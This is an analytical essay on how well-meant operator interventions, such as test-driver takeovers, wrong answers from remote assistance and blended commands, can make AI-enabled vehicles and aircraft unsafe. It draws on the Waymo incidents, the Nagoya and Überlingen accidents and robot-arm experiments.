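# How Well-Meant Operator Intervention Can Make AI-Enabled Control Systems Unsafe

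## The sense-plan-act loop and what counts as a hazardous intervention

An AI-enabled control system controls a physical process using software that has learned part of its job from data. Examples include self-driving cars, surgical robots, flexible factories and smart electricity grids. Engineers call whatever is being controlled the plant, whether it is a car, an aircraft or a patient's blood glucose. In the sense-plan-act loop, the software observes the plant and its surroundings, chooses an action, carries it out and observes again, usually many times a second.

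An operator is anyone with the authority to inform, direct, override or stop the system while it runs, on site or remotely. An intervention is any operator input that changes what the loop would otherwise have done. Safety engineers have long treated intervention as a protection, because a responsible person can take over if the machine fails. But in *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) write that "even well-intended human interaction may lead to unsafe behavior", which they list as one reason it is hard to state precisely when an AI system is safe. They mention this only briefly and give no example. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* (2022) similarly warns that human supervisors can add to the risk when designers don't account for the extra complexity they bring.

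### The loop in an emergency braking system

Rueß and Burton's running example is automated emergency braking, which slows the car (the plant) when a collision looks imminent.

First, in the sensing step, learned software turns raw sensor signals into a context model, roughly a list of nearby objects with a position, a bounding box and a motion vector for each. The list can be wrong because a manhole cover can return a spurious radar echo or lens flare can distort a camera image, so Rueß and Burton suggest attaching a confidence level to each object. In the planning step, the system uses the list to work out whether the car's present path ends in a crash and, if so, how to respond. In the acting step, it applies the brakes. The car slows, the scene changes, and the loop repeats with new measurements.

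Emergency braking systems usually brake one to two seconds before the calculated crash, according to a slide presentation by Seiniger (2021). At 50 km/h a car covers 13.9 metres in a second, and at a hard deceleration of 8 m/s² it needs about 12 metres to stop. A system that brakes one second away from a stationary car stops with less than two metres to spare. If it waited another 0.2 seconds for someone to approve the plan, the car would still be doing about 14 km/h when it hit. No one can approve a plan that fast, so Rueß and Burton say that emergency braking has to work without human intervention.

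Braking sooner can also be dangerous. Seiniger notes that false braking can endanger other traffic, and that the system cannot reliably determine what the driver intends. The driver may have seen the obstacle and be about to steer around it. According to Seiniger, braking becomes safe once steering can no longer avoid the crash.

Rueß and Burton describe the system as overriding the driver, whereas the rules for passenger cars let the driver override the system. Under Regulation 152 of UNECE, the UN body that writes vehicle rules for many countries, the driver can take control at any time through a conscious action such as steering or flooring the accelerator. ICAT's *AIS 185* (2026), an Indian standard, copies the wording. Both descriptions are right, because the system overrides the driver only until the driver acts. Seiniger's reason for giving the driver priority is that the crash calculation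 may be wrong. The driver's reading of the road may be wrong too, and a priority rule can't determine which of the two is better informed at a given moment.

### Where an operator can enter

An operator can intervene at five places in the sense-plan-act loop. One is sensing, where the operator supplies information, as when a remote assistant tells a stopped vehicle that the object ahead is only a plastic bag.

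Operators who enter the loop at planning set goals or approve plans. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, use a route planner to show how much their influence can vary. The planner may present one route that the driver can only accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or consult the driver throughout, from the time of departure onwards. When it consults the driver throughout, the driver's answers shape every later step, whether they are good or mistaken.

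Direct commands to the actuators skip both stages. The driver turns the wheel or presses a pedal and the car responds, whatever the context model contains. GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025) records that at a UN session in September 2025, the car industry's representative named pressing the accelerator as one way to suppress unwanted emergency braking.

An operator can also change the mode, the setting that determines how the automation responds to the same input. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a hazard analysis manual, gives the example of aircraft wheel brakes. The crew choose between automatic, normal and manual braking, arm the brake control unit beforehand, and switch it off if it malfunctions. A choice the crew make well before touchdown can therefore determine how the brakes respond on the runway.

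Stopping the system can create a hazard, even though it looks like the safest intervention. A car that halts in a live traffic lane, for example, becomes an obstacle. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) observes that people avoid the emergency stop because restarting takes time, and let a doubtful process keep running. It proposes a separate button that interrupts the automation for a preset period, after which the automation resumes and signals that it has done so. This would also help people who switch an assistant off and forget to switch it back on.

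A single movement by the operator can enter the sense-plan-act loop at two places. When a test driver grabs the wheel of a self-driving car, the driver gives a steering command and, in the usual design, also turns off self-driving mode.

### Process models, hazards and the safety envelope

Any controller, human or software, acts on assumptions about the plant and the other controllers. Leveson and Thomas call these assumptions the process model, though a person's is usually called a mental model. In software, the process model consists of stored values, and an emergency braking system's context model is part of its process model. Problems arise when a process model doesn't match the facts, and they get worse when two controllers have different process models.

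Their handbook gives a good example. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in Moscow, in a crosswind, and the switches that register weight on the wheels did not trip. The software therefore treated the aircraft as still flying and kept its thrust reversers shut, since these slow an aircraft after landing and must not deploy in flight. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy as usual. With little runway left, they called up high engine power to stop sooner, but the engines drove the aircraft forward until it hit a highway embankment. Nothing had broken, and the switches, the software and the pilots had each responded reasonably to the information available.

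The same pattern occurs in slower machines. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) analyses a robot for breast screening and finds several unsafe actions at transitions, where the robot's program is designed as if the user is standing still or has confirmed being ready, but the user is tired or unsure what comes next. Here also, every component may be working as intended.

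Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case surroundings. One of their examples is a vehicle that fails to keep a safe distance from obstacles. They exclude causes such as "operator is distracted", which is only one way a system might get into the dangerous state. By the same reasoning, the hazard in a takeover is any dangerous state it puts the car in, not the takeover itself, and that state is a hazard even if no loss follows.

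The safety envelope is the set of states that designers have established as safe and that the system must not leave. Rueß and Burton call this set S and require the emergency braking function EB to satisfy EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that if braking starts from a state in S, the car ends up in a state in S. The formula leaves out the driver, and adding one takes much more work on the safety specification. Even without the driver, the formula lets us define an unsafe intervention as one that takes the system out of S when the loop alone would have kept it in.

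### Three conditions

An intervention is hazardous and well-meant when three conditions hold together:

- The operator meant to reduce risk or to help the task along.
- The input changed the course that the system was on.
- That course, without the input, would have been safer.

"Safer" is judged by the actual circumstances, including those the operator could not see, and a safer outcome may still be dangerous. The Moscow aircraft might have overrun the runway even with its engines at idle, but that outcome counts as safer because the aircraft would have been going more slowly.

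"Without the input" needs a more precise definition. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, show why with the example of an autonomous car that detects a stationary vehicle eight seconds ahead. The manufacturer allows drivers ten seconds to respond to an alert, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting its driver, Bob, who is injured. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the swerve spared Bob a worse injury. But Bob says he would have found a way round if the car had alerted him, and if he is right, the swerve left him worse off than an alert would have. The facts are the same in both versions, so whether the swerve harmed Bob depends on which alternatives the model includes. For operator interventions, the analyst has to fix the comparison beforehand, and the natural choice is the loop continuing without the intervention. Comparing the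 intervention with the best action available to the operator would measure the operator's skill instead.

The conditions also exclude some similar cases. Sabotage fails the first condition because the saboteur wants the harm. Misuse for convenience fails it too, as when a driver disables a warning because the noise is annoying, although such misuse can be hard to tell apart from a well-meant intervention. UN Regulation 131 for heavy vehicles, available on EUR-Lex, includes the concern that false braking may lead drivers to switch emergency braking off. A lorry driver who does so for peace and quiet is misusing the controls, while one who fears that a false stop will cause a pile-up behind is making a well-meant intervention, quite possibly a hazardous one.

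Inattention fails the first condition for another reason, which is that the operator does not intend the input at all, even if it changes the vehicle's course. In June 2018 a driver for Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, apparently dozed off alone in one of its minivans. According to Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep*, the driver touched the gas pedal, which switched the software off, then slept through the warnings while the van ran into the highway median.

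Failure to intervene does not meet the second condition. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, distinguish a "bad intervention" from a "missed intervention". In a bad intervention, the main driver is on a correct course and the second driver, whose job is to step in, wrongly does so. In a missed intervention, the main driver errs and the second driver lets it happen. They classify the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 as a missed intervention because neither the Autopilot software nor the human driver braked for a lorry crossing the road.

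Chiodo and colleagues instead sort failures by where they arise. They class fatigue, overload and "incongruous intentions" as failures of the human component, late notification and too little time to react as failures of the process, and incomplete information as a failure of the interface. The two schemes combine reasonably well. A hazardous, well-meant intervention can originate in any of these categories, and knowing which one helps in deciding what to repair.

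### Mountain View, 19 October 2018

Waymo's account on the California DMV form *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) describes a collision on El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. At 7:16 on a clear, dry morning, a Waymo minivan was driving itself at about 21 mph in the second lane from the left. A car in the lane to its left began to move across to get round a box truck. Waymo's test driver took manual control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to change into the lane on the right. A motorcycle behind the minivan, travelling at about 28 mph, had just entered that lane to overtake. The motorcycle and the minivan's right rear corner collided, and the rider went to hospital.

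The company's chief executive gave more detail in a blog post, *The very human challenge of safe driving*. The other car had moved abruptly, and the test driver, who did not see the motorcyclist, reacted "to avoid what he thought would be a collision". The software had been tracking both vehicles all along. In Waymo's simulation of the same scene without the takeover, the software slowed the minivan and nudged it sideways within its lane, without hitting anyone.

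The case clearly meets the first two conditions. Both accounts describe a man trying to avoid a crash, and his input plainly changed the car's course. Both accounts come from Waymo, but that matters little for judging his motive, since nobody has suggested a different one. His process model was missing a motorcycle that the software's included.

On the form, Waymo ticked "Conventional Mode" as the vehicle's mode, which was accurate because the driver was steering when the vehicles touched. But anyone who counts crashes by that box will count this one as ordinary human driving and miss the change of control that led to it.

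### What a simulation by the interested company can show

The third condition rests on the simulation, and commentators quickly objected to it. The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Spins Tragedy Into Triumph for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) answered the claim that the software would have avoided the accident with "Of course it would have." TechHQ's *Human crashes robot-driven car* complained that Waymo had released no data from the incident. Both objections are reasonable, though The Truth About Cars also mentions that Waymo runs such a simulation every time a driver takes control. Running the simulation was therefore routine, but the decision to publish its result may not have been.

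Waymo stood to gain from showing that its software had been on a safe course. Awad and colleagues asked people to assign blame in hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. When only one of two drivers had erred, that driver received nearly all the blame, and it hardly mattered whether the driver was human or machine. In the first study, with 786 participants, the blame rating for that driver was about 63 points higher than for the driver who had made no mistake. If a company can show that its software was on a safe course, the crash becomes one in which only the human erred. Because the test driver worked for Waymo, this would not necessarily remove the company's liability, but it would protect the reputation of the software, which is what Waymo sells.

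None of this makes the result false, but it combines two claims that require different amounts of trust. The first is that the takeover led to the motorcyclist's injury. This requires only that the software would have stayed out of the right-hand lane, which is easy to believe of a system that was tracking a motorcycle there. The claim holds even if the minivan would then have hit the merging car, unless that impact had pushed the minivan sideways into the rider. The second claim is that the takeover made the outcome worse overall. This also requires that the merging car would have missed the minivan, or done less damage than the minivan did, and the only evidence for that is the simulation.

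That part is where a simulation is weakest. The recorded data cover real events up to the takeover. After that, the other drivers were responding to a minivan that was swerving right, so a simulation in which it brakes instead needs a model of how they would have responded, including whether the merging driver would have carried on or pulled back. Waymo's post describes one outcome and leaves out how the merging car behaved in the simulation, which version of the software Waymo used, and whether the result held under small changes in speed and distance.

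An outside investigator with access to the software could do better. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (2023) develops a method for investigating what a car's decision program would have done in different circumstances after a crash, using an SMT solver, a tool that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical constraints. Unlike a single replay, one question can cover a range of circumstances, for example whether there is any speed of the merging car at which the program would have moved right. The investigator would still have to assume how the other road users would have behaved, but the assumption would be explicit and a critic could vary it.

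Based on public information, the Mountain View takeover very probably counts as a hazardous, well-meant intervention with respect to the motorcyclist, and probably does overall. One crash cannot show how often test drivers' takeovers help. Only simulation across a whole fleet could begin to answer that question.

### When the intervention was reasonable

Suppose that the test driver did what most careful drivers would have done. Was the intervention still hazardous?

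The motorcycle was going 7 mph faster than the minivan, so it gained about three metres every second. If it was five metres behind the minivan's bumper when it pulled out, it drew level with the rear corner roughly a second and a half later. A driver who checked the right-hand lane two seconds before the swerve could have found it empty. But Waymo trains its test drivers in defensive driving, which typically teaches drivers to look again before changing lanes. Where and when he looked is not public. The chief executive blamed a split-second decision made with too little context, which seems fair but is also the explanation that reflects best on the company's training programme.

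One could define harm in a way that excludes such cases. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, judge harm by comparison with a default action, and they let whoever applies the definition choose the default. If the default is whatever a careful test driver does, a reasonable takeover cannot count as harmful, because it is the default. Beckers and colleagues object with the example of a doctor who follows the guidelines in prescribing a standard medicine but still harms the patient, who has a very rare and severe allergic reaction. They prefer to compare the outcome with a default level of wellbeing, so that an act can be both justified and harmful.

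Their view suits the purpose better because a designer wants to know which inputs make the system less safe, and the motorcyclist's injury is evidence of that however sensible the driver was. The three conditions therefore deliberately leave out fault. The record has a separate entry for whether the operator acted reasonably, given what he could see and the time he had, which helps determine the repair. An unreasonable takeover is a case for training or for choosing drivers more carefully. More training will not help much after a reasonable takeover. The driver needed to know the motorcycle's position, which the software already had, and getting that to him within a second is a problem of interface design.

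Keeping the two entries apart also protects the operator. Chiodo and colleagues warn that a person in the loop can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame while a faulty arrangement stays in service. If "hazardous" meant "blameworthy", every finding of a hazardous intervention would make this outcome more likely, and test drivers would have good reason to keep quiet about their near misses.

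## When an operator gives the machine wrong information

An operator can make a vehicle unsafe without touching its controls, by giving it wrong information. In remote assistance, a distant person advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself. If that person misunderstands the road situation, the error can enter the vehicle's process model, and the vehicle then acts on it. At Mountain View, by contrast, the test driver's misunderstanding affected the minivan only through his steering.

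### How remote assistance works

Driverless cars request help when their software can't interpret a scene with enough confidence. In one example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), traffic cones at a construction site stand in an odd pattern, and the car sends a human agent a question about which lane they close. The agent looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and answers. In harder cases the agent may tell the car to use a particular lane or propose a path for it.

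Agents don't watch the cars between questions. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, so an agent usually hasn't seen what led up to the scene. Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, a letter to US Senator Edward Markey, that if nobody answers, a truck running Aurora's driving software makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told the senator, in a reply published with Interiano's, that agents answer within seconds and that its cars resolve the vast majority of questions themselves before an agent has replied.

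The safety of this arrangement depends on how the planner uses the answer. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) classifies remote operation by how the vehicle's software processes the person's input. In remote assistance, the person may supply information, such as what an object is, or may release a manoeuvre that the software has proposed. The planner can weigh the information as evidence against sensor data, but a release is permission to act without anything further.

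A yes-or-no question can blur the difference between giving information and giving permission. If the program holds the car still until an agent answers "No", that answer works as permission to drive, even if the agent thought they were only describing a picture.

### Austin, 12 January 2026

At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms were extended on the driver's side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and remain stopped. The road has two through lanes each way and no divider.

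NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, gives the following sequence based on video. An empty, oncoming Waymo in the left eastbound lane was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the left westbound lane. The stopped Waymo sent a remote agent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the right eastbound lane before the agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, as did the car behind it. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none crashed.

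The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause when it released this account on 3 March 2026, and it had apparently published no final report by early December. School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), therefore overstates what the NTSB had found. It is well established that the agent gave a wrong answer, but not yet why the agent gave it or why one wrong answer was enough to move the car.

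The incident probably meets the three conditions for a hazardous, well-meant intervention. Nobody has suggested that the agent meant to do anything but help, and the stationary car drove off after the agent answered. The third condition is less certain because Waymo's cars often settle a question without the agent. Without the answer, this car might have waited until the stop arms folded in, or it might have misclassified the bus on its own and driven off. Working out which would have happened requires inspecting software that only Waymo has access to.

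### The wider school-bus problem

Remote agents are not the main known reason that Waymo cars have passed school buses. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began investigating in October 2025 after a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) mentions no remote agent.

Waymo later traced a series of such incidents to its own software. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, a software update released on 20 August 2025 changed how its cars predicted the movements of other road users. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions from this fault. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November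 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street.

Most of the reported incidents happened after the update, so on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and there were 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

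NHTSA has not yet identified the causes of the later incidents, and wrong answers from agents may have caused more of them. Even before the Austin case, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), dated 3 December, asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote agent used to decide that a car could proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of any remote assistance in each incident.

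### How much a "No" should count

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a car's software estimates a 90% chance that a bus has active signals. Agents say "No" 5% of the time when the signals are active and 95% of the time when they are not.

Take 1,000 buses like this. The 900 with active signals produce 45 wrong "No" answers, and the other 100 produce 95 correct ones. So 45 of the 140 "No" answers, or about 32%, are about a bus with active signals. As a formula:

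P(active | "No") = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32

Even though the agent is right 95% of the time, a "No" still leaves almost a one in three chance that children are boarding, because the software already had strong evidence that the signals were active. A single answer that reliable can't cancel that evidence.

Whether the car should move also depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the signals are active after the answer, H the cost of passing a bus with active signals, and D the cost of waiting needlessly for one without. The car should stay put when the expected cost of going is higher than the expected cost of waiting:

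p × H > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently H/D > (1 − p)/p

With p at 32%, the right-hand side is about 2.1, so the car should stay if passing wrongly is more than about twice as bad as waiting needlessly. The true ratio must be far higher than two, because a wrongful pass could kill a child, while a needless wait annoys the drivers behind. If the ratio is 1,000, the car should move only when p is below about 0.1%.

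The table shows the chance that the signals are active after an agent says "No", for different starting beliefs and rates of wrongly saying "No". Agents still correctly say "No" 95% of the time when the signals are off.

| Software's belief before asking | Agent misses 5% of active signals | Agent misses 1% | Agent misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 8.7% | 0.94% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.11% |
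| 10% | 0.58% | 0.12% | 0.012% |

At a cost ratio of 1,000, the car should go only in the case shown in the bottom right-hand cell. In the original example, a "Yes" would raise the software's belief from 90% to 99.4%, but the car should stay put after either answer, so there was no point in asking. For a single "No" to justify moving from a 90% belief, agents could miss active signals only about once in 9,500 times. A designer who lets the car go after one "No" is either assuming that agents are about that accurate, assuming that the car asks only when its belief that the signals are active is already low, or treating the answer as permission without having done the calculation.

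Asking more people is of limited help, because agents who look at the same unclear video will tend to make the same mistake. If they erred independently, each further "No" would divide the odds by 19, and the car would need four of them. The 5% error rate may also be too low here, since cars send questions about scenes that are hard for them to interpret, and those are probably harder than average for people too. Waiting often gives better evidence, because a bus that has finished loading folds in its stop arms and leaves.

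### Whether the car can reject a wrong answer

Several companies told Senator Markey that their vehicles can reject bad advice. In the letters published with Interiano's, May Mobility says its software must validate any suggestion and can reject it. Zoox says its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo says its software "can refuse any guidance it deems unsafe". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* concludes that every company gave such an assurance and that the Austin incident casts doubt on it. The published letters do not quite support "every", since Tesla's describes only a "safety envelope" of limits on remote commands, such as on speed and connection quality.

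I think the assurance is much more believable for paths than for facts. When an agent proposes a path, the car can check it with its own sensors. Motional's letter says that its vehicle won't proceed if it detects an object in the planned path, and Waymo's describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. An answer about a bus's signals is harder to check, because the car asked only after its sensors had failed to settle the question. Once the planner accepts an answer that the signals are off, its context model records them as off, and any later safety check that uses this model won't flag driving past the bus.

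A check for collisions wouldn't necessarily help either. The lane beside a loading bus may be completely clear, and the law makes drivers stop because a child may run into it a moment later. Whether Waymo's software works in this way is not public. But if it does, the company's statement and the Austin incident are consistent, because the wrong answer changed what the software would "deem" unsafe. The assurance would then be true and give no protection against this kind of error. (Designs that refuse human commands raise further questions, which come later.)

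### What may have shaped the answer

Nobody has established why the agent said "No", so the explanations here are conjecture.

Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. The lack of a US licence seems an unlikely explanation, because Waymo requires its agents to hold a licence and those with Philippine licences work in the Philippines, not Michigan. So does a delayed picture, because the car was standing still and the stop arms were still out when it left.

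The wording of the prompt looks like a better candidate. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, and "No" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus, that its signals are off, or that the agent can't see any signals. The car should respond differently to the last of these. The prompt also lets the car go when the agent fails to notice something, because the agent then answers "No". If the prompt had been "Are the red lights off and the stop arms folded in?", an agent who couldn't see them clearly would be more likely to say "No", and the car would stay stopped.

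The agent may have had a poor view of the bus. Three cars passed between it and the Waymo, and could have briefly hidden part of it. Flashing lights are dark for part of each cycle, so an agent who looked quickly could have seen them unlit. According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo has been running tests with the school district to understand the lighting patterns better. This suggests that the company found the patterns hard to interpret, though its concern may have been how the software interprets them. The 3D picture could also mislead an agent if it left out the same signals that the software was unsure about.

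In Austin, cars driving past a school bus are weak evidence that it isn't loading, because the school district has reported thousands of stop-arm violations in a school year, the vast majority by human drivers. Still, four cars had driven past this bus by the time the agent answered, and it would be natural to infer that it wasn't loading. The driver behind the Waymo may have made the same inference from the Waymo.

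Time pressure could have added to any of these. Waymo told the senator that it measures agents by correctness and handling time, and that it decertifies them instantly for mistakes. An unsure agent therefore has a reason to answer quickly and a reason to look again, and which the agent does probably depends on whether the screen offers "I can't tell" as an answer. If it doesn't, a simple fix would be to add that option and keep the car stopped whenever an agent chooses it.

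## When a person and an automatic system give conflicting commands

In Austin, the car no longer had a basis for a conflicting command once the agent had answered. In other cases, the person and the automation keep sending conflicting commands to the same machine. Designers can combine these commands in three ways, each of which can fail even when both commands are sensible.

### Blending, priority and switching

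Blending adds or averages the two commands. When a driver and a lane-keeping motor turn the same steering column, their forces add, while software for a robot arm may average the operator's and the planner's target positions for the hand. Under a priority rule, both controllers may issue commands, but the machine carries out only the command with priority, as when a driver's pedal overrides emergency braking. With switching, only one controller is in charge at a time, and the other has no effect until control switches to it.

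Blending sounds like a fair compromise, but it can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. Suppose an obstacle lies straight ahead. The person steers to pass one metre to its left and the machine one metre to its right. If x is the sideways distance from the obstacle's centre, with left as negative, and α is the machine's share of the blend, then

x = (1 − α) × (−1) + α × (+1) = 2α − 1

With equal shares, x is zero and the vehicle hits the obstacle in the middle. If the vehicle must pass at least half a metre from the centre to clear it, every α between 0.25 and 0.75 causes a collision.

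The average of two safe choices is always safe if the safe set is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The safe positions in an empty lane form a convex set, so two controllers that disagree about where to drive in it can safely average their choices. An obstacle makes a hole in the set, so the average of passing on the left and passing on the right may hit the obstacle. Averaging speeds can also be unsafe. If one controller brakes to stop before a junction and the other accelerates to clear it, the average may leave the car in the middle of the junction.

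Some systems give the machine's command less weight the more it differs from the person's. This helps when the two commands differ greatly, but commands to pass a thin pole on opposite sides may differ very little. In the example above, if both commands just clear the obstacle, passing half a metre to either side, any blend of them hits it.

### What the robot-arm experiments found

Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, address this problem in robot arms. They still blend the two commands, but their software, BarrierIK, then looks for joint angles that bring the hand close to the blended position without breaking a limit on how the arm may approach obstacles. They compared BarrierIK with one program that ignores obstacles and another that penalizes closeness to them but can accept some of that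 penalty to follow the command more closely.

In the first experiment, the simulated arm followed a fixed path 40 times per task with each program. In one task, it moved a tool through four openings in a shelf, along a path designed to clip the edges. The arm averaged 44.1 collisions with no obstacle avoidance, 19.3 with the cost-based program and 16.8 with BarrierIK. Among slowly moving obstacles, it averaged 13.4 with no avoidance, 1.6 with the cost-based program and 2.1 with BarrierIK. BarrierIK was no better at preventing contact there, although its contacts were shorter and shallower. This experiment tests only the filter, because no person took part and the software did no blending.

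The second experiment did involve blending. Ten people in virtual reality used a simulated arm to move three cubes into a basket through clutter. Each tried all three programs with and without blended assistance, five times per combination. Assistance increased collisions under both programs that lacked BarrierIK. Assisted operators had fewer collisions with BarrierIK than with the other two programs, but operators using BarrierIK without assistance had the fewest of all.

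The experiment had ten participants, and Guler and colleagues call these results trends, without claiming statistical significance for the collision counts. They don't report whether both commands were safe just before each collision. The assistance system used simple rules to derive its goal positions from the target objects, so some of its commands may have been unsafe before blending. The arithmetic shows that blending two safe commands can cause a collision. The experiment makes it plausible that this happens in practice, but doesn't show how often.

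Participants' preferences are a poor guide to safety here. Some liked assisted control with BarrierIK best, while others preferred unassisted control with the program that ignored obstacles.

### When switching is worth its cost

Switching control between the person and the automatic system avoids averaging their commands, unless control switches so quickly that the machine follows something close to the average anyway. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, prefer switching partly because blending requires the operator to supply a command at every step. They work out when a person should take over from automation that hasn't asked for help.

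Let A be the expected future cost if the automation stays in control, and B the expected cost if the person takes over. Let h be the cost of attempting the takeover, such as the effort of switching attention, and p the probability that the person carries it through. The attempt is worthwhile when

p × (A − B) > h, or equivalently A − B > h/p

If h is 1 and p is 0.5, the person's control has to be better by more than 2. A hesitant operator therefore needs a stronger reason to step in than a decisive operator does.

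The formula assumes that the person and the system use the same estimates of A and B, but real conflicts are usually about those estimates. At Mountain View, the test driver's estimates would have differed from the software's because only the software had detected the motorcycle.

### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

The next two accidents show how conflicting commands from a person and an automatic system can become dangerous, although neither involved AI. Investigators could follow the mechanism second by second from the flight recorders.

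The first officer of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was flying the approach to Nagoya in Japan by hand. According to Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), he accidentally triggered a lever just below the thrust-lever knob at about 1,070 feet. This selected go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The crew still meant to land, so he pushed the control wheel forward. Thirteen seconds after he triggered the lever, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, probably to get back onto the approach path. Go-around mode was still on. (How crews misread modes is a subject of its own, which comes next.)

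An A300 can pitch its nose up or down in two ways. The whole horizontal stabiliser at the tail tilts, and hinged elevators along its rear edge move separately. The first officer's push moved the elevators nose-down, while the autopilot tilted the stabiliser nose-up from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees, close to its limit, over about 18 seconds. At first the two effects cancelled out. But the stabiliser has about three times the surface area of the elevators, so each degree it moves affects pitch much more than a degree of elevator movement.

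It made sense for the first officer to push, because the runway was ahead and the captain was telling him to. The captain's reasons are less certain. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on, or he may have thought that the first officer had cancelled go-around mode. He may also have expected, from his years on Boeing 747s, that a pilot could overpower the autopilot. The autopilot's process model contained an instruction to climb, and the aircraft was not climbing, so the autopilot commanded more nose-up trim.

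When the first officer switched the autopilots off, the stabiliser stayed where they had left it. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. As the aircraft slowed, an automatic protection against stalling set the engines to full thrust, and with the stabiliser in that position the extra thrust lifted the nose further. The captain took over and pushed the wheel fully forward, then gave up on landing and applied full power himself. The nose rose to 52 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer triggered the lever. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

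The pilot nominally had priority. A firm enough push disconnected the autopilot from the elevators, which Airbus intended as protection against a faulty autopilot. But the autopilot still controlled the stabiliser. The aircraft responded to the combined effect of both surfaces, so giving the pilot priority over only one of them had the effect of blending the two sets of commands.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

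A Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany at night. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of the ground. TCAS exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, issues a resolution advisory, a spoken instruction to climb or descend. It coordinates the advisories so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

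According to the German air accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004), the controller noticed the conflict late and began telling the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's pilot pushed the nose down. In the same second, TCAS issued "climb" in the Tupolev and "descend" in the Boeing, whose pilot complied. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS command to climb, but the commander replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. Both aircraft descended until they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

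| Party | Process model | Command or action | Why it made sense alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Both aircraft at 36,000 feet; unaware of the TCAS advisories | Told the Tupolev to descend | The Boeing would pass above if it stayed level |
| TCAS | Both flight paths, without the controller's instruction | Tupolev to climb, Boeing to descend | The aircraft would separate if both crews complied |
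| Tupolev commander | The controller had seen the conflict and chosen a solution | Continued the descent | A company manual described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions |
| Boeing crew | Another aircraft was close, and TCAS had issued an advisory | Descended | Procedure required them to follow the advisory |

Either plan would have worked alone. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. As in the obstacle example, the two plans conflicted, this time over up and down rather than left and right. Each aircraft carried out one plan's command in full, rather than an average of the two, but the aircraft followed different plans.

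### Force and authority

At Nagoya, the first officer's and the autopilot's commands acted on the aircraft at the same time, and the resulting aerodynamic forces determined what it did. Pushing harder could not resolve the conflict, because the longer the first officer held the wheel forward, the further the autopilot tilted the stabiliser against him. Pilots also fought an automatically moving stabiliser in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

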